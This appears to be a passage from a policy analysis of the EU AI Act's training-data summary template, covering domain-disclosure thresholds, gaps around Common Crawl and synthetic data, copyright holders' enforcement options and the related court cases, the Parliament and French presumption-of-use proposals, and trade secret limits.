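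Rough interpolation between these few points suggests that, across all of C4, the top 10% of domains hold about three quarters of the tokens and the top 1,000 hold around 7%.

| Crawl | Named by a large company | Share of content | Named by a small company | Share of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 domains, Zipf's law | 1,000 | 76% | 500 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 domains, Zipf's law | 100,000 | 84% | 1,000 | 52% |
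| 15.9 million domains, Zipf's law | 1.59 million | 87% | 1,000 | 44% |
| 15.9 million domains, sizes as in C4 | 1.59 million | about 75% | 1,000 | about 7% |

The small-company rule is very sensitive to the assumed exponent. For 1,000,000 domains, an exponent of 0.8 instead of 1 lowers the large company's share from 84% to 61%, but the small company's from 52% to 21%. A start-up could comply fully and still leave more than nine tenths of a broad crawl undescribed, apart from the general account of the kinds of websites.

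The 10% rule, however, would cover even small websites. On a dataset like C4, it would produce a list of 1.6 million domain names. Tietze's personal blog, at rank 328,137 with 71,000 tokens, or about half a novel, would be among them. If sizes keep falling at the same rate, the last domain on the list would have around 15,000 tokens, a few dozen pages of text. Such a list would be a serious disclosure, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) both give categories of websites and no names.

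A narrow crawl can be far more concentrated than a broad one. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset of German academic websites in which 37 hosts supply half of the text from web pages, and the eight largest supply a third of it. With data like that, a reader could learn most of what there is to know about the sources from even a short list.

The domains outside the top 10% also tend to be different kinds of sites from those at the top. Longpre and colleagues had annotators classify about 2,000 randomly sampled domains and compare them with the largest domains in C4 and two similar datasets. Half of the largest domains were news sites, compared with 5% of the random sample. In the random sample, 71% belonged to organisations or individuals and another 15% were blogs. A quarter of the largest sites had a paywall, compared with 2% of the random sample. So the people with the least money for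 lawyers are the most likely to be missing from the list. Many of them probably do not mind, but those who do have to ask the company whether it used their site.

The form also doesn't make clear what "size" means here. For public datasets and for the overall size bands, providers count the data after pre-processing, but they rank domains by the content they scraped. A site full of repetitive product pages could therefore rank high even if filters removed nearly all of them.

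### One list for text, images and video

The draft asked for the top domains in each modality, but the final version asks for a ranking "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Open Future objected that a company could read this as permission for a single ranking, in which one modality crowds out the rest. Two weeks after publication, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers did not know whether to rank by modality or in total, or how to measure size. The Commission was preparing guidance at the time. Its FAQ repeats the 10% figure without mentioning modalities.

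The unit used to rank domains can change the whole list. If a company scraped 1,000,000 domains and obtained 10 trillion tokens of text and 1 million hours of video, the text would take up 40 terabytes at four bytes per token, and the video would take up 1,000 terabytes at one gigabyte per hour. In the random sample by Longpre and colleagues, 19% of domains contained video. That share would be 190,000 domains here, but the list has room for only 100,000. If the company ranks by bytes, websites with video could take every place, leaving out an archive of newspaper articles without video. If it transcribes the videos and ranks by tokens, text sites take most of the places and a film-maker's site is left out.

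The wording supports both readings. "Representative" would be pointless if a company could let one modality displace the others, so a list with only video sites on it probably breaks the rule. But the 3% threshold for public datasets applies expressly to each modality, so the Commission could have written the same rule for domains and did not. A company could reasonably conclude that it must provide one list with a fair number of domains for each modality. Open Future wants the top 10% for text, for images and for video, all combined. That reading avoids comparing bytes with tokens, and its only real drawback is a longer file.

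### Common Crawl and the missing list

The domain rule applies only to websites that the provider scraped or had someone else scrape for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, and the form expressly excludes it from the section on crawled data. If a company sends its own crawler to 1,000,000 domains, it has to publish 100,000 domain names. A company that downloads the same pages from Common Crawl only has to name the dataset and link to it.

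This gap matters because Common Crawl is widely used, directly or through filtered versions such as C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Longpre and colleagues count 33.2 million domains in RefinedWeb and 45.2 million in Dolma. Using these datasets would not add any domain names to a summary.

One argument for the exception is that Common Crawl is open to everyone and publishes an index of the pages in each release, so a website owner can look up her own domain without the AI company's help. The index also includes the small sites that the domain list leaves out. But she needs to know which releases the company used, and the company has to give only the dataset's name and a link. If it used only part of the dataset, it must describe its "general approach" to choosing that part. The index also doesn't show which pages remained after the company's filtering.

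A robots.txt file can block some crawlers and admit others, and many website owners block AI companies' crawlers but not Common Crawl's. Longpre and colleagues found in April 2024 that, among the largest domains in C4, websites with 25.9% of the tokens completely blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while websites with 13.3% blocked Common Crawl's. A publisher that blocks a company's crawler can therefore still have its articles in the company's training data through Common Crawl. The publisher would have to look for this in the summary's answer about opt-outs, where the provider should also describe the protocols that its dataset suppliers respected.

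### Platforms and copied works

The form defines a domain name by its top two levels, as in example.com, so a blog at jane.blogspot.com appears as blogspot.com, together with every other blog on the service. Blogging platforms supply a lot of training data. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) includes Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr among its top domains. In *OmniCorpus* (2024), a dataset that combines images with the text around them, blogging platforms account for nearly 9% of the documents, and Blogspot and WordPress host over 10% of the images. Blogspot would probably be on every company's list, and a writer there would learn only that the company had scraped some blogs on the platform, not whether hers was one of them.

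Other entries would be just as hard to interpret. The website with the most text in C4 is patents.google.com, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). It would be listed as google.com, together with whatever else the AI company scraped from Google's services. Online shops often keep their photographs on a server owned by the company that provides their shop software. Elazar and colleagues found that one such address, cdn.shopify.com, supplies about 6% of LAION-2B-en, and the thousands of shops that use it would all be listed as shopify.com. Read literally, the rule even shortens bbc.co.uk to co.uk, which the Commission surely did not intend.

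A novelist's opt-out covers only her own website, but somebody may have posted her book on a document-sharing service, a forum or a pirate site. Tech Newsday's *Researchers reveal source of AI's unending pool of knowledge* (2023) reports that the Washington Post's analysis of C4 found at least 27 sites that the US government lists as markets for pirated or counterfeit goods. If one of those sites is on a company's list, every author has reason to be suspicious but no evidence about a particular book. If the novelist's own website is missing from the list, she still doesn't know whether the company used copies posted elsewhere.

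Raising the threshold from 10% to 100% would not help the blogger on the platform or the novelist. The blogger would need the summary to list page addresses, as the French task force proposed, or at least the full name of her blog. The novelist would need someone to search the data for her text.

### User data, synthetic data and other sources

The provider answers two yes-or-no questions about user data. The first is whether it trained the model on people's interactions with its AI models, such as the questions they typed, and the second is whether it used data from its other services, such as email and social media. If either answer is yes, the provider describes the services and ticks the modalities. It does not state how many people's data it used, or from which years or countries. The European Commission calls this "minimal information" and points out that the summary doesn't replace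 the notices that data protection law requires. A plain yes or no may still be more useful than a long privacy policy to someone who wants to know whether a company trains on her messages. Data that a customer supplies to fine-tune a model for its own purposes does not count as user data.

The template requires more detail about synthetic data. The provider must name each general-purpose model on the market that it used to generate training data and link to that model's summary, if there is one. It must also describe any other models it used. The section covers reinforcement learning in which an AI model rates the answers. It excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, and the form gives writing text descriptions of images as an example. A company could therefore train an image generator on a billion captions written by another company's model without naming that model. The captions probably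 affect the generator's training about as much as the images do, so the distinction between enriching data and creating it is hard to defend here.

Companies describe all other data in a narrative under "other sources". The form lists offline material, printed works that the company digitised itself, and examples that people wrote or labelled for it. This puts some of the most valuable data under the least specific question. A company that bought and scanned a million books could simply write that it had digitised printed books. If it had downloaded the same books as a public dataset, the 3% rule might have required it to name the collection.

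A provider reports each dataset only in the section that fits best, except that synthetic data has its own rules. Public synthetic datasets go with the public datasets, while synthetic data that a contractor makes for the provider goes with the provider's own synthetic data. Reporting each dataset in one section prevents double counting, but it also lets the provider choose the section in borderline cases, and some sections require much more detail than others.

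### Opt-outs and illegal content

Section 3 covers only two kinds of processing. One is the handling of opt-outs, for which the provider states whether it signed the Code of Practice and describes the measures it took to respect reservations of rights before and during collection. It must include the protocols it honoured, such as robots.txt. A website owner can check whether the protocol she uses is among them, which may be the most practical information on the form for her if her domain is not listed.

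The provider describes in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. The form gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples of measures. It calls them "advisable" where the data is likely to contain illegal material, so it does not itself create a duty to filter. It expressly excludes data selection for other purposes, such as making the model more capable.

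Open Future predicted that companies would fill this field with stock phrases about state-of-the-art filtering, and that the template would let them. It argued that under the final text, researchers can't tell whether a company balanced its data by gender, and individuals can't tell whether it anonymised their social media posts. Both complaints are correct, but the Commission decided to protect the "precise manner" in which providers curate their data, and a description detailed enough for an audit would reveal some of that. The criticism about stock phrases is harder to answer, because a company could report which categories of illegal content it screened for, in which modalities, and roughly how much it removed, without revealing any keywords. The form asks for none of these.

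### Updates and modified models

The form starts with a version number and links to earlier versions, so readers can follow how the data changed. One summary may cover several models if its content would be the same for all of them. If a company builds several versions on the same released model and trains them on different data, each version's summary need only cover the additional data and link to the original model's summary. Readers must follow these links to see the full summary of a version's training data.

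The same applies when one company modifies another's model heavily enough to become its provider. The thresholds apply to the data the modifier added. If the modifier fine-tuned the model on four public datasets of similar size, it has to name all four, so its summary may be more specific than the original provider's. Limiting the duty to the added data seems fair, because the modifier usually doesn't know what the original provider used.

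If the original model has no summary, the chain of summaries is incomplete. Models from before August 2025 may still lack one, so a company could modify such a model today and publish a complete and correct summary that describes only a tiny fraction of the training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, encountered this with Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, which they understood to be a modification of an earlier model whose data the summary did not cover. They were unsure how the law treats such cases and did not lower the summary's score.

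Open Future saw a related loophole: a company could present a new model as an update of one already on the market and claim the later deadline. The Commission's notice requires an updated summary when a provider trains a released model on additional data, but it doesn't cover what happens if the released model has no summary to update.

Open Future credited the Commission with covering every stage of training and adopting Open Future's classification of sources, and it blamed industry lobbying for the missing detail. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought that the Commission had to weigh real burdens and real secrets, and warned against using the template to demand "overly detailed information". The public record does not show how the Commission weighed these burdens and secrets. Blankvoort and colleagues, who broke the template down into 242 checks to grade companies' answers, could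 not find out why it contains some fields and not others that seemed just as plausible, because the final drafting took place in private. They also found that its open text fields led companies to answer in very different forms, and they recommend more structure.

The Commission reserved the right to revise the template in light of experience, even before enforcement began in August 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published that September, still used the same fields and size bands.

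## What copyright holders need to know and whether the summary tells them

Six days after the Commission published the template, 40 organisations representing authors, performers, publishers, producers, news agencies and picture libraries rejected it in the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by the recording industry body IFPI. They also rejected the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, calling the outcome "a missed opportunity". They said the template would not give sufficient transparency about most of the works that companies train on. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and Parliament and the member states to challenge it.

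The statement shows how wide the opposition was, but the signatories don't name any field of the template that should change. They quote Recital 107's aim to "facilitate" copyright enforcement but leave out that, under the same recital, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. They mostly assume the argument about enforcement that their complaint depends on.

### The argument from enforcement

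Copyright holders argue that the law must make companies tell them which works they used. They reason that a right is worth little if its holder can't show that somebody has breached it, that showing a breach requires knowing that a company used a particular work, and that only the company knows which works it used.

Copyright holders need information about training to check whether companies respect their opt-outs, though they can protect their work in some other ways without it. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta financed, points out that copyright still applies to what a trained model generates, and argues that the training stage is not necessarily the best place to protect creators. A publisher can recognise its own article in a chatbot's answer without knowing how the model was trained. But EU law also lets a writer refuse to have her work mined at all, and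 a company can ignore that refusal without its model ever repeating a sentence of hers.

Proof that a company trained on a work may not be enough to prove that it breached copyright. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a paper with Google funding, argue that training is not in itself reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not store protected expression. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, considers training to be reproduction in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but generally lawful under the exception for text and data mining. If the Court agrees with him, training on a work would breach copyright mainly when the owner had opted out or the company had no lawful access to the copy. Even the itemised list of works that many copyright holders want would not show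 either of these, because the owner would also need to know when the company copied the work and where it got it.

Copyright holders can also find out some things without the company's help. A website's server logs record visits by crawlers, usually with each crawler's declared name, and anyone can search a public dataset. These methods don't help with scanned books, private purchases or pirated downloads. Companies also know less than copyright holders assume, because they can't easily tell which of their documents are under copyright or who owns them. But a company that keeps its data can search it for a given text, so it can answer a question about one novel much more easily than it can list every work it used.

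Even if all three premises hold, they support disclosure only to people with a plausible claim, who could get an answer from the company in private, from an official intermediary or through a court. The premises do not by themselves justify publication. Under the Act, the summary only has to make enforcement easier, and it does that if a newspaper can learn from it which company scraped its website, even if the newspaper still has to prove its case.

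### A newspaper, a novelist and a photographer

The summary makes enforcement easier for some copyright holders than for others. Suppose a large newspaper added an opt-out to its robots.txt file in June 2024, and a company's summary lists the newspaper's domain among the sites it scraped between January 2023 and December 2025. The newspaper then knows that the company copied material from its site and trained on some of it. The collection period includes time before and after the opt-out, so the summary doesn't show whether the company ignored it. But the summary also names the company's crawlers, which the newspaper can look for in its server logs. If a crawler fetched 40,000 articles in 2025, the logs give the newspaper dates and page addresses that the summary alone couldn't.

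The newspaper still has to prove that it owns the rights in those articles, some of which may belong to freelancers or news agencies, and that its opt-out was valid. It may also have to argue about territory, since Szpunar treats it as an open question whether EU law protects works against training outside the EU. The special right that EU law gives press publishers probably won't help, because he considers that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the newspaper would have to rely on copyright in the articles themselves.

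All this assumes that the company published domain names, which OpenAI and xAI did not do in the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.5. It also assumes that the company used its own crawler, because articles taken from Common Crawl add no domain names to a summary.

By contrast, the novelist has a strong legal case if a company trained on the pirated collection that includes her book, but she may struggle to prove that it did. The mining exception requires lawful access, and the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) states that lawful access excludes pirated copies. If the collection counts as a public dataset, the company has to name it only above the 3% threshold. A pirated library of 200,000 novels comes to some 27 billion tokens, so the company would have to name it only if it used less than 0.9 trillion tokens of public text in total.

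If the company names the collection, a copyright holder can look for her title in it and has most of what she needs. Otherwise, she gets a general description of smaller datasets and a paragraph on how the company avoids illegal content. A company can truthfully say that it blocks well-known pirate sites while still holding an older copy of a pirated library.

The best-known disclosure of this kind came from a US lawsuit brought by Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors. Meyer (2025), in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*, reports that evidence in the case showed that Meta knowingly trained its models on LibGen, a library of pirated books. In US lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial. Courts in most of continental Europe give claimants much less access, so European novelists depend more on what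 companies publish.

The photographer learns something that was already nearly certain. She posts her pictures on a large platform, and the platform's domain is on the company's list. She may never have had the chance to opt out there herself, because the platform's owner controls its robots.txt file. She also can't tell from the domain name how many pictures the company took. Suppose it took one image in every 50, at random, and she has posted 200. The chance that it took at least one of hers is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, but the chance that it took any particular picture is only 2%. She can be almost sure that the company copied her work and still be unable to name a photograph that it copied, which a copyright claim normally requires.

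A named dataset would help her more than a named platform. LAION's image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, so if the company lists one, she can search it for her own pictures. If the platform belongs to the company that trained the model, the section on user data should at least confirm that the company used the platform's images. She would then have to check whether she allowed this when she accepted the platform's terms. If the platform sold its archive to an AI company, she sees a "yes" beside licensed data and perhaps a tick beside "image".

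Proving that a picture is hers can also be difficult. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a blog run by the industry association CCIA, argues against storing opt-outs in a file's metadata, the hidden information about its author and origin, partly because websites routinely strip metadata and it can't reliably show who owns a work. CCIA makes this point to spare developers an obligation, but missing or unreliable metadata also means that a company can't easily match a photograph to its owner, even if it wants to.

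### Asking the company, or asking a court

For websites missing from the list, copyright holders can use the voluntary check, which the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) recommends again. The check is most useful to owners of small websites and takes little work for a company that has already ranked its domains.

To use this check, the owner has to ask each company separately, and companies can ignore her without breaking any rule. She can't verify a "no", and the fines for misleading the Commission don't apply to answers to private enquiries. For the photographer, a reply that the company scraped her platform adds nothing. The novelist could ask about the pirate sites that host her book, if she can find them, but a company that got the collection through a file-sharing network or from a contractor could correctly say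 that it never scraped those sites. A search for the text of a work would help both, but the recommendation doesn't clearly cover that.

The Commission adds that the check doesn't affect other remedies, such as Article 8 of Directive 2004/48/EC, which harmonised the enforcement of intellectual property rights. Under Article 8, a court hearing an infringement case can order the infringer, and certain others involved on a commercial scale, to disclose information on the "origin and distribution networks" of infringing goods or services. This can include the names of suppliers and the quantities involved. The claimant's request must be justified and proportionate.

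Lawmakers wrote this rule with counterfeit goods in mind. A handbag maker that finds a fake in a shop already has evidence of infringement and can make the shopkeeper say who supplied it. The novelist only suspects that the company used her book. She would have to persuade a court that the trained model, or the chatbot built on it, is an infringing good or service and that its training data counts as its "origin". A court might accept this, but probably not before she has shown that the company used her book.

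Article 6 of the same directive fits her problem better. It lets a court order the opposing party to produce specific evidence under its control, subject to the protection of confidential information. The claimant must first present "reasonably available evidence" that supports her claim, and the public summary could provide it. A listed domain, or a named dataset that contains her book, could be enough for a judge to order the company to search its data. A summary with only general categories would give her very little to present.

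### What two court cases show about evidence

Two European cases show how much depends on the evidence a claimant can find without the AI company's help. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It claimed that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles and reproduced those articles in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. One example involved bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026). The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers.

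Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the questions on training, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles and because training is not an online use. He did write that the chatbot had "presumably" used the articles in its answers. Gemini can search the web while it answers, so a reply that closely follows a recent article is a good sign that it found the article, but little evidence that the article was in its training data. Like Company's evidence therefore supported only its claim about the answers.

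The finding leaves open whether Google trained on the articles, because the Court of Justice works from the facts that the national court sends it, and the file from Budapest contained nothing on this point. According to the Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the Court not to draw broad conclusions from an uncertain factual record. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending before the Court.

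The events in the case took place before the AI Act entered into force, so Like Company had no summary to consult. If Google had published one that included the company's portals in its domain list, the list would have supported the assumption, even without naming any articles. But Szpunar also thinks that the mining exception generally covers training, so Like Company might still have lost, on the law instead of on the facts, unless it had opted out.

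GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, didn't need a summary to sue OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court largely ruled in its favour on 11 November 2025. GEMA showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT produce the lyrics. The court compared these answers with the originals and found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so it concluded that the models had memorised them. It treated the memorised lyrics in the model as a reproduction that the mining exception doesn't cover. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

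This kind of evidence comes from the model itself, so a company can't withhold it by writing a vague summary, but it works much better for some claimants than for others. Models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data. Famous lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, while a regional newspaper's report on a council meeting may appear once or twice. If a model can't reproduce the report, that doesn't show it wasn't trained on it, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. According to Eunseo Hong's report for Courthouse News, a judge at the hearing in Like Company asked Google whether it acknowledged the risk of memorisation. Its lawyer replied that nobody could rule it out completely for statistical systems, but that there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

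The Munich court also upheld GEMA's claim for information from OpenAI, after finding an infringement. Claimants therefore get access to the company's records only if they can make the model reproduce their work, though those who can't probably need the records more.

### Parliament's list and presumption

The European Parliament wants to close this gap with a more detailed disclosure and a penalty for withholding it. It adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution is a request to the Commission and does not change the law.

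In its recitals, Parliament calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". The duty would apply to companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that provide models, and would include material that a chatbot retrieves while answering. Parliament is more cautious in the numbered paragraphs, which contain its actual requests. There it asks the Commission to keep improving the template and to propose that companies give "transparency and source documentation" to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). Parliament says the intermediary could notify copyright holders when a company has used their work.

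Parliament also asks for a rebuttable presumption. If a company hasn't fully met the transparency obligations "set out in this resolution", a court would presume that it used the claimant's protected works for training or retrieval unless the company proves otherwise. A company that loses would pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs. According to COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), an earlier version called for a presumption that companies could not rebut, and the final wording is more proportionate.

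The legal trade publication SCL, in *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI*, remarked that the list and the crawling records don't "sound entirely realistic". At roughly 1,000 tokens per page, 10 trillion tokens of web text is 10 billion pages, and a list with 100 bytes per page would take up a terabyte. An office with a database could easily store that, and copyright holders would only need to search it. Deciding which of the 10 billion items belong on the list is harder, as it was with Parliament's 2023 amendment to the AI Act. The company could avoid this by listing everything. The EUIPO still couldn't notify the photographer, because it couldn't identify them as the owner.

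The presumption reaches further than its wording suggests because its condition refers to Parliament's own demands, not to the Act. A company could fill in every field of the Commission's template correctly and still fall under the presumption for lack of an itemised list. If hardly any company can produce a complete list, the presumption would apply to almost every model on the market. Some supporters may want that, but it would then be a general shift in the burden of proof and would hardly reward better disclosure.

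In its reply, the Commission did not commit to either proposal. It pointed to the template and the voluntary check, and said it would explore "complementary mechanisms" to help copyright holders get the information they need. It is also finishing a study on a registry of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. Such a registry could help the photographer because it would recognise her picture on any website, even if its metadata had been changed or removed. It would protect her against future copying but would not show her what companies have already copied.

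### The French presumption of use

France has gone further with its own bill. National talks between copyright holders and AI companies had failed to produce a shared solution, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. The Senate adopted the bill on 8 April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee left its single article unchanged in June. Under the bill, a court would presume that a company used a protected work if a single indication made this plausible. The indication could come from the model's development, deployment or output, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), a news summary written by AI. The company could then rebut the presumption.

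The strongest criticism in the Assembly was about this low threshold. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, proposed requiring a body of "consistent and serious" indications instead of just one. In the photographer's case, a platform's domain name on a company's list might make it plausible that the company used a particular picture of hers, even if the chance is only 2%. If one domain name were enough, a court would presume for each picture that the company used it, which is probably false, although the company almost certainly used some of them.

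A second objection is that companies would have to prove they did not use a work. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this impossible and predicts more lawsuits and damage to French AI. "Impossible" is too strong, because a company that has kept its training data can search it for a novel and show the court the result. It would be harder to rule out the use of fragments or translations, or to show what was in a deleted dataset, and smaller developers may not have kept good records.

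Patent law has handled a similar problem for decades. A patent on a manufacturing process is hard to enforce because the process takes place inside the competitor's factory. Article 34 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, therefore lets courts require a competitor that makes an identical product to prove that it used a different process. One of the two grounds is a substantial likelihood that the competitor used the patented process, if the patent owner has made reasonable efforts to find out and failed. The French bill is based on this idea, but it sets a lower bar than "substantial likelihood" and doesn't require reasonable efforts to find out.

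Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC8*, proposed to limit the presumption to works whose owners had opted out. The mining exception generally makes it lawful to train on other works, so presuming that they were used would generally not establish infringement. But the limit would exclude the novelist if she never opted out, even if a company trained on a pirated copy of her work, which is illegal whether or not she opted out. In *Amendement N° AC4* (2026), Bothorel proposed to delete the article, using arguments from France's National Bar Council, including that EU law already harmonises the field.

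Bothorel's *Amendement N° AC9* (2026), the amendment that matters most for the summary, would have ruled out the presumption for any company that meets its transparency obligations under Article 53 of the AI Act. The committee rejected it. That seems right as long as the template stays as it is, because a company could comply fully without naming a pirated library of 200,000 novels, and the amendment would then have protected that company against the people with the best claims.

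Without a rule like this, however, the bill gives companies a reason to disclose less. A company that publishes 1.6 million domain names gives the owner of each website an indication that it used their work, while one that describes its sources as "news sites and forums" gives them almost none. Parliament's presumption has the opposite effect in principle, because it applies only to companies that disclose too little, but its standard is so high that few could meet it. A workable version would probably combine the two by exempting companies that answer questions about individual works truthfully and on time, which neither text does.

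AI companies have lobbied hard against the bill. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, opposes it in the name of technological sovereignty and prefers a tax, Le Fil IA reports. Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, reports that industry groups warned that some models might leave France but gave no examples. Biga counts a presumption of use among the "major barriers" to data access. The brief's headline estimate is that the current opt-out system preserves €942 billion in potential additional GDP by 2035, compared with a system in which companies need permission for every work. A presumption would leave the opt-out system in place, so the figure does not measure its cost.

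The bill has not become law. Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, reports that the culture committee approved a compromise amendment on 18 November 2026. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day, in time reserved for the Socialist group, but ran out of time, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

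## Which details of training data count as trade secrets

AI companies answer most requests for a more detailed summary by saying that it would expose their trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret, so this claim can be checked for each kind of information. The definition easily covers some of what a company knows about its training data but hardly applies to other parts.

### The three conditions

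The definition is in Article 2(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Information is a trade secret only if it meets all three conditions:

1. It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with this kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
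3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The first condition covers information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A combination can therefore be secret even if every part of it is public. For example, a company may be the only one that knows it trained its best model on Wikipedia, GitHub and patent databases in a ratio of two to five to one.

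Potential value is enough to meet the second condition. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that information usually has value if losing it would weaken the company's ability to compete. Trivial information doesn't count, and the value has to come from the secrecy. For example, the fact that an AI company used medical textbooks is worth almost nothing to rivals, who would have guessed it, even though the collection itself may be worth millions to the company.

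Large AI companies rarely have trouble meeting the third condition, and Open Future accepts that they go to great lengths to keep this information secret. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against a California disclosure law, describes confidentiality clauses for all employees, restricted storage locations, and access that expires when it is no longer needed for a project.

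WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that the EU definition of a trade secret follows the wording of the TRIPS treaty. The American test is much the same, so xAI's lawsuit is also useful for judging the European claims.

### Laws that require disclosure

A company may have to publish information even if it is a trade secret. The directive is aimed at unlawful conduct, such as an employee taking files to a competitor. Under Article 1(2)(b), it does not affect EU and national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, for reasons of public interest. The AI Act contains such a rule, so a company can't use the directive to justify leaving a field of the template empty. Under Recital 20, trade secret protection also should not extend to disclosures that serve the public interest by revealing illegal activity, so an employee who revealed that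 a company had trained on pirated books would probably have a good defence.

Any protection companies have against disclosing trade secrets in the summary comes mainly from the AI Act itself. Recital 107 calls for "due account" of the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which means weighing that need without treating it as decisive. Article 53 supports this reading. Point (b), on documentation for downstream developers, expressly preserves trade secret protection, while point (d), on the summary, has no such clause. Companies can reply that point (d) didn't need one because the AI Office would write the template with their secrets in mind. That is plausible, but it would mean that the AI Office does the weighing when it writes the template, and it gives no individual company a veto.

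Recital 107 also mentions "confidential business information", which neither the Act nor the directive defines. The term presumably covers information that fails one of the three conditions for a trade secret but that a company still has good reason to keep private. News that a company's talks with a picture agency had collapsed, for example, could embarrass both sides without giving any rival an advantage. Open Future's analysis does not address this wider category. The wider term probably helps companies less than it seems to, because secrecy should count for less against a copyright holder's interest in knowing the information when a rival could make little use of it.

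### What the industry wants to keep secret

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE takes a more moderate position in *Copyright and AI* (2024) than CCIA, which demands that trade secrets be safeguarded "at all costs". DIGITALEUROPE accepts that the summary should help copyright holders find out whether AI companies used their content. Providers would name their main datasets, including large private ones, and describe the rest in a narrative.

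In return, DIGITALEUROPE wants the template to leave out how companies filter, process and enrich their data, the data's statistical properties, training parameters such as the model's weights, and confidential licensing agreements. None of the rival templates required the weights. The rest of the list is more reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with what DIGITALEUROPE offers, because the names of the main datasets would not tell most copyright holders whether a company used their work. DIGITALEUROPE's offer to name large private datasets does go further than the final template.

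*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, says more bluntly that the public summary would jeopardise trade secrets, and gives "detailed information on training datasets" as an example. It doesn't explain what a competitor could do with that information. The paper dates from early 2025, when the Code of Practice was still in draft. Its only specific complaint about feasibility is that companies may not know when they collected the data for older models. The Commission later allowed gaps for such models if companies justify them. The paper also recommends bands instead of precise counts for classifying models, and the final template uses bands for the amount of training data.

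### Five kinds of information

**Names of public datasets.** A dataset anyone can download can't be secret, as Open Future argues, but the fact that a particular company trained on it may be. That fact might meet the second condition, commercial value, if the dataset is obscure, but not if it is well known. A rival learns almost nothing from hearing that a company used Common Crawl. If it hears that the company used an obscure collection of solved engineering problems, it can download the collection the same afternoon. xAI similarly argues that any developer looking for legal texts would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of the Government Publishing Office or Justia, a legal information website.

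**Crawled domains.** The owner of a website can find a company's crawler in the server logs, and independent discovery is a lawful way to learn a trade secret under Article 3 of the directive. But the owner sees only visits to their own website and can't tell from the logs whether the company trained on what it copied. Hardly anyone could assemble the logs of 100,000 websites, except perhaps firms that handle traffic for many of them. The full list is therefore probably secret "as a body", even though each entry is known to somebody.

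The list's commercial value is more doubtful. Suppose two companies each publish 100,000 domain names, and 90,000 are on both lists. Each company learns of 10,000 websites it missed and can crawl them the next day. This has some value, but a broad crawl finds most large websites anyway, and the list doesn't show which ones improved the model. The ranking would probably help a rival more than the names, because it shows where most of the content came from. Website owners would learn just as much from an alphabetical list, and rivals would learn less.

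The price of a licensing deal is probably the clearest trade secret among the details of training data. If it became public, the next publisher would ask for as much, and a rival would know what it had to outbid. The European Parliament and Council give information on customers and suppliers as a typical example of what businesses keep confidential. Until one of the parties announces a deal, its existence can also be a trade secret, because a rival that knew of it could approach the same publisher.

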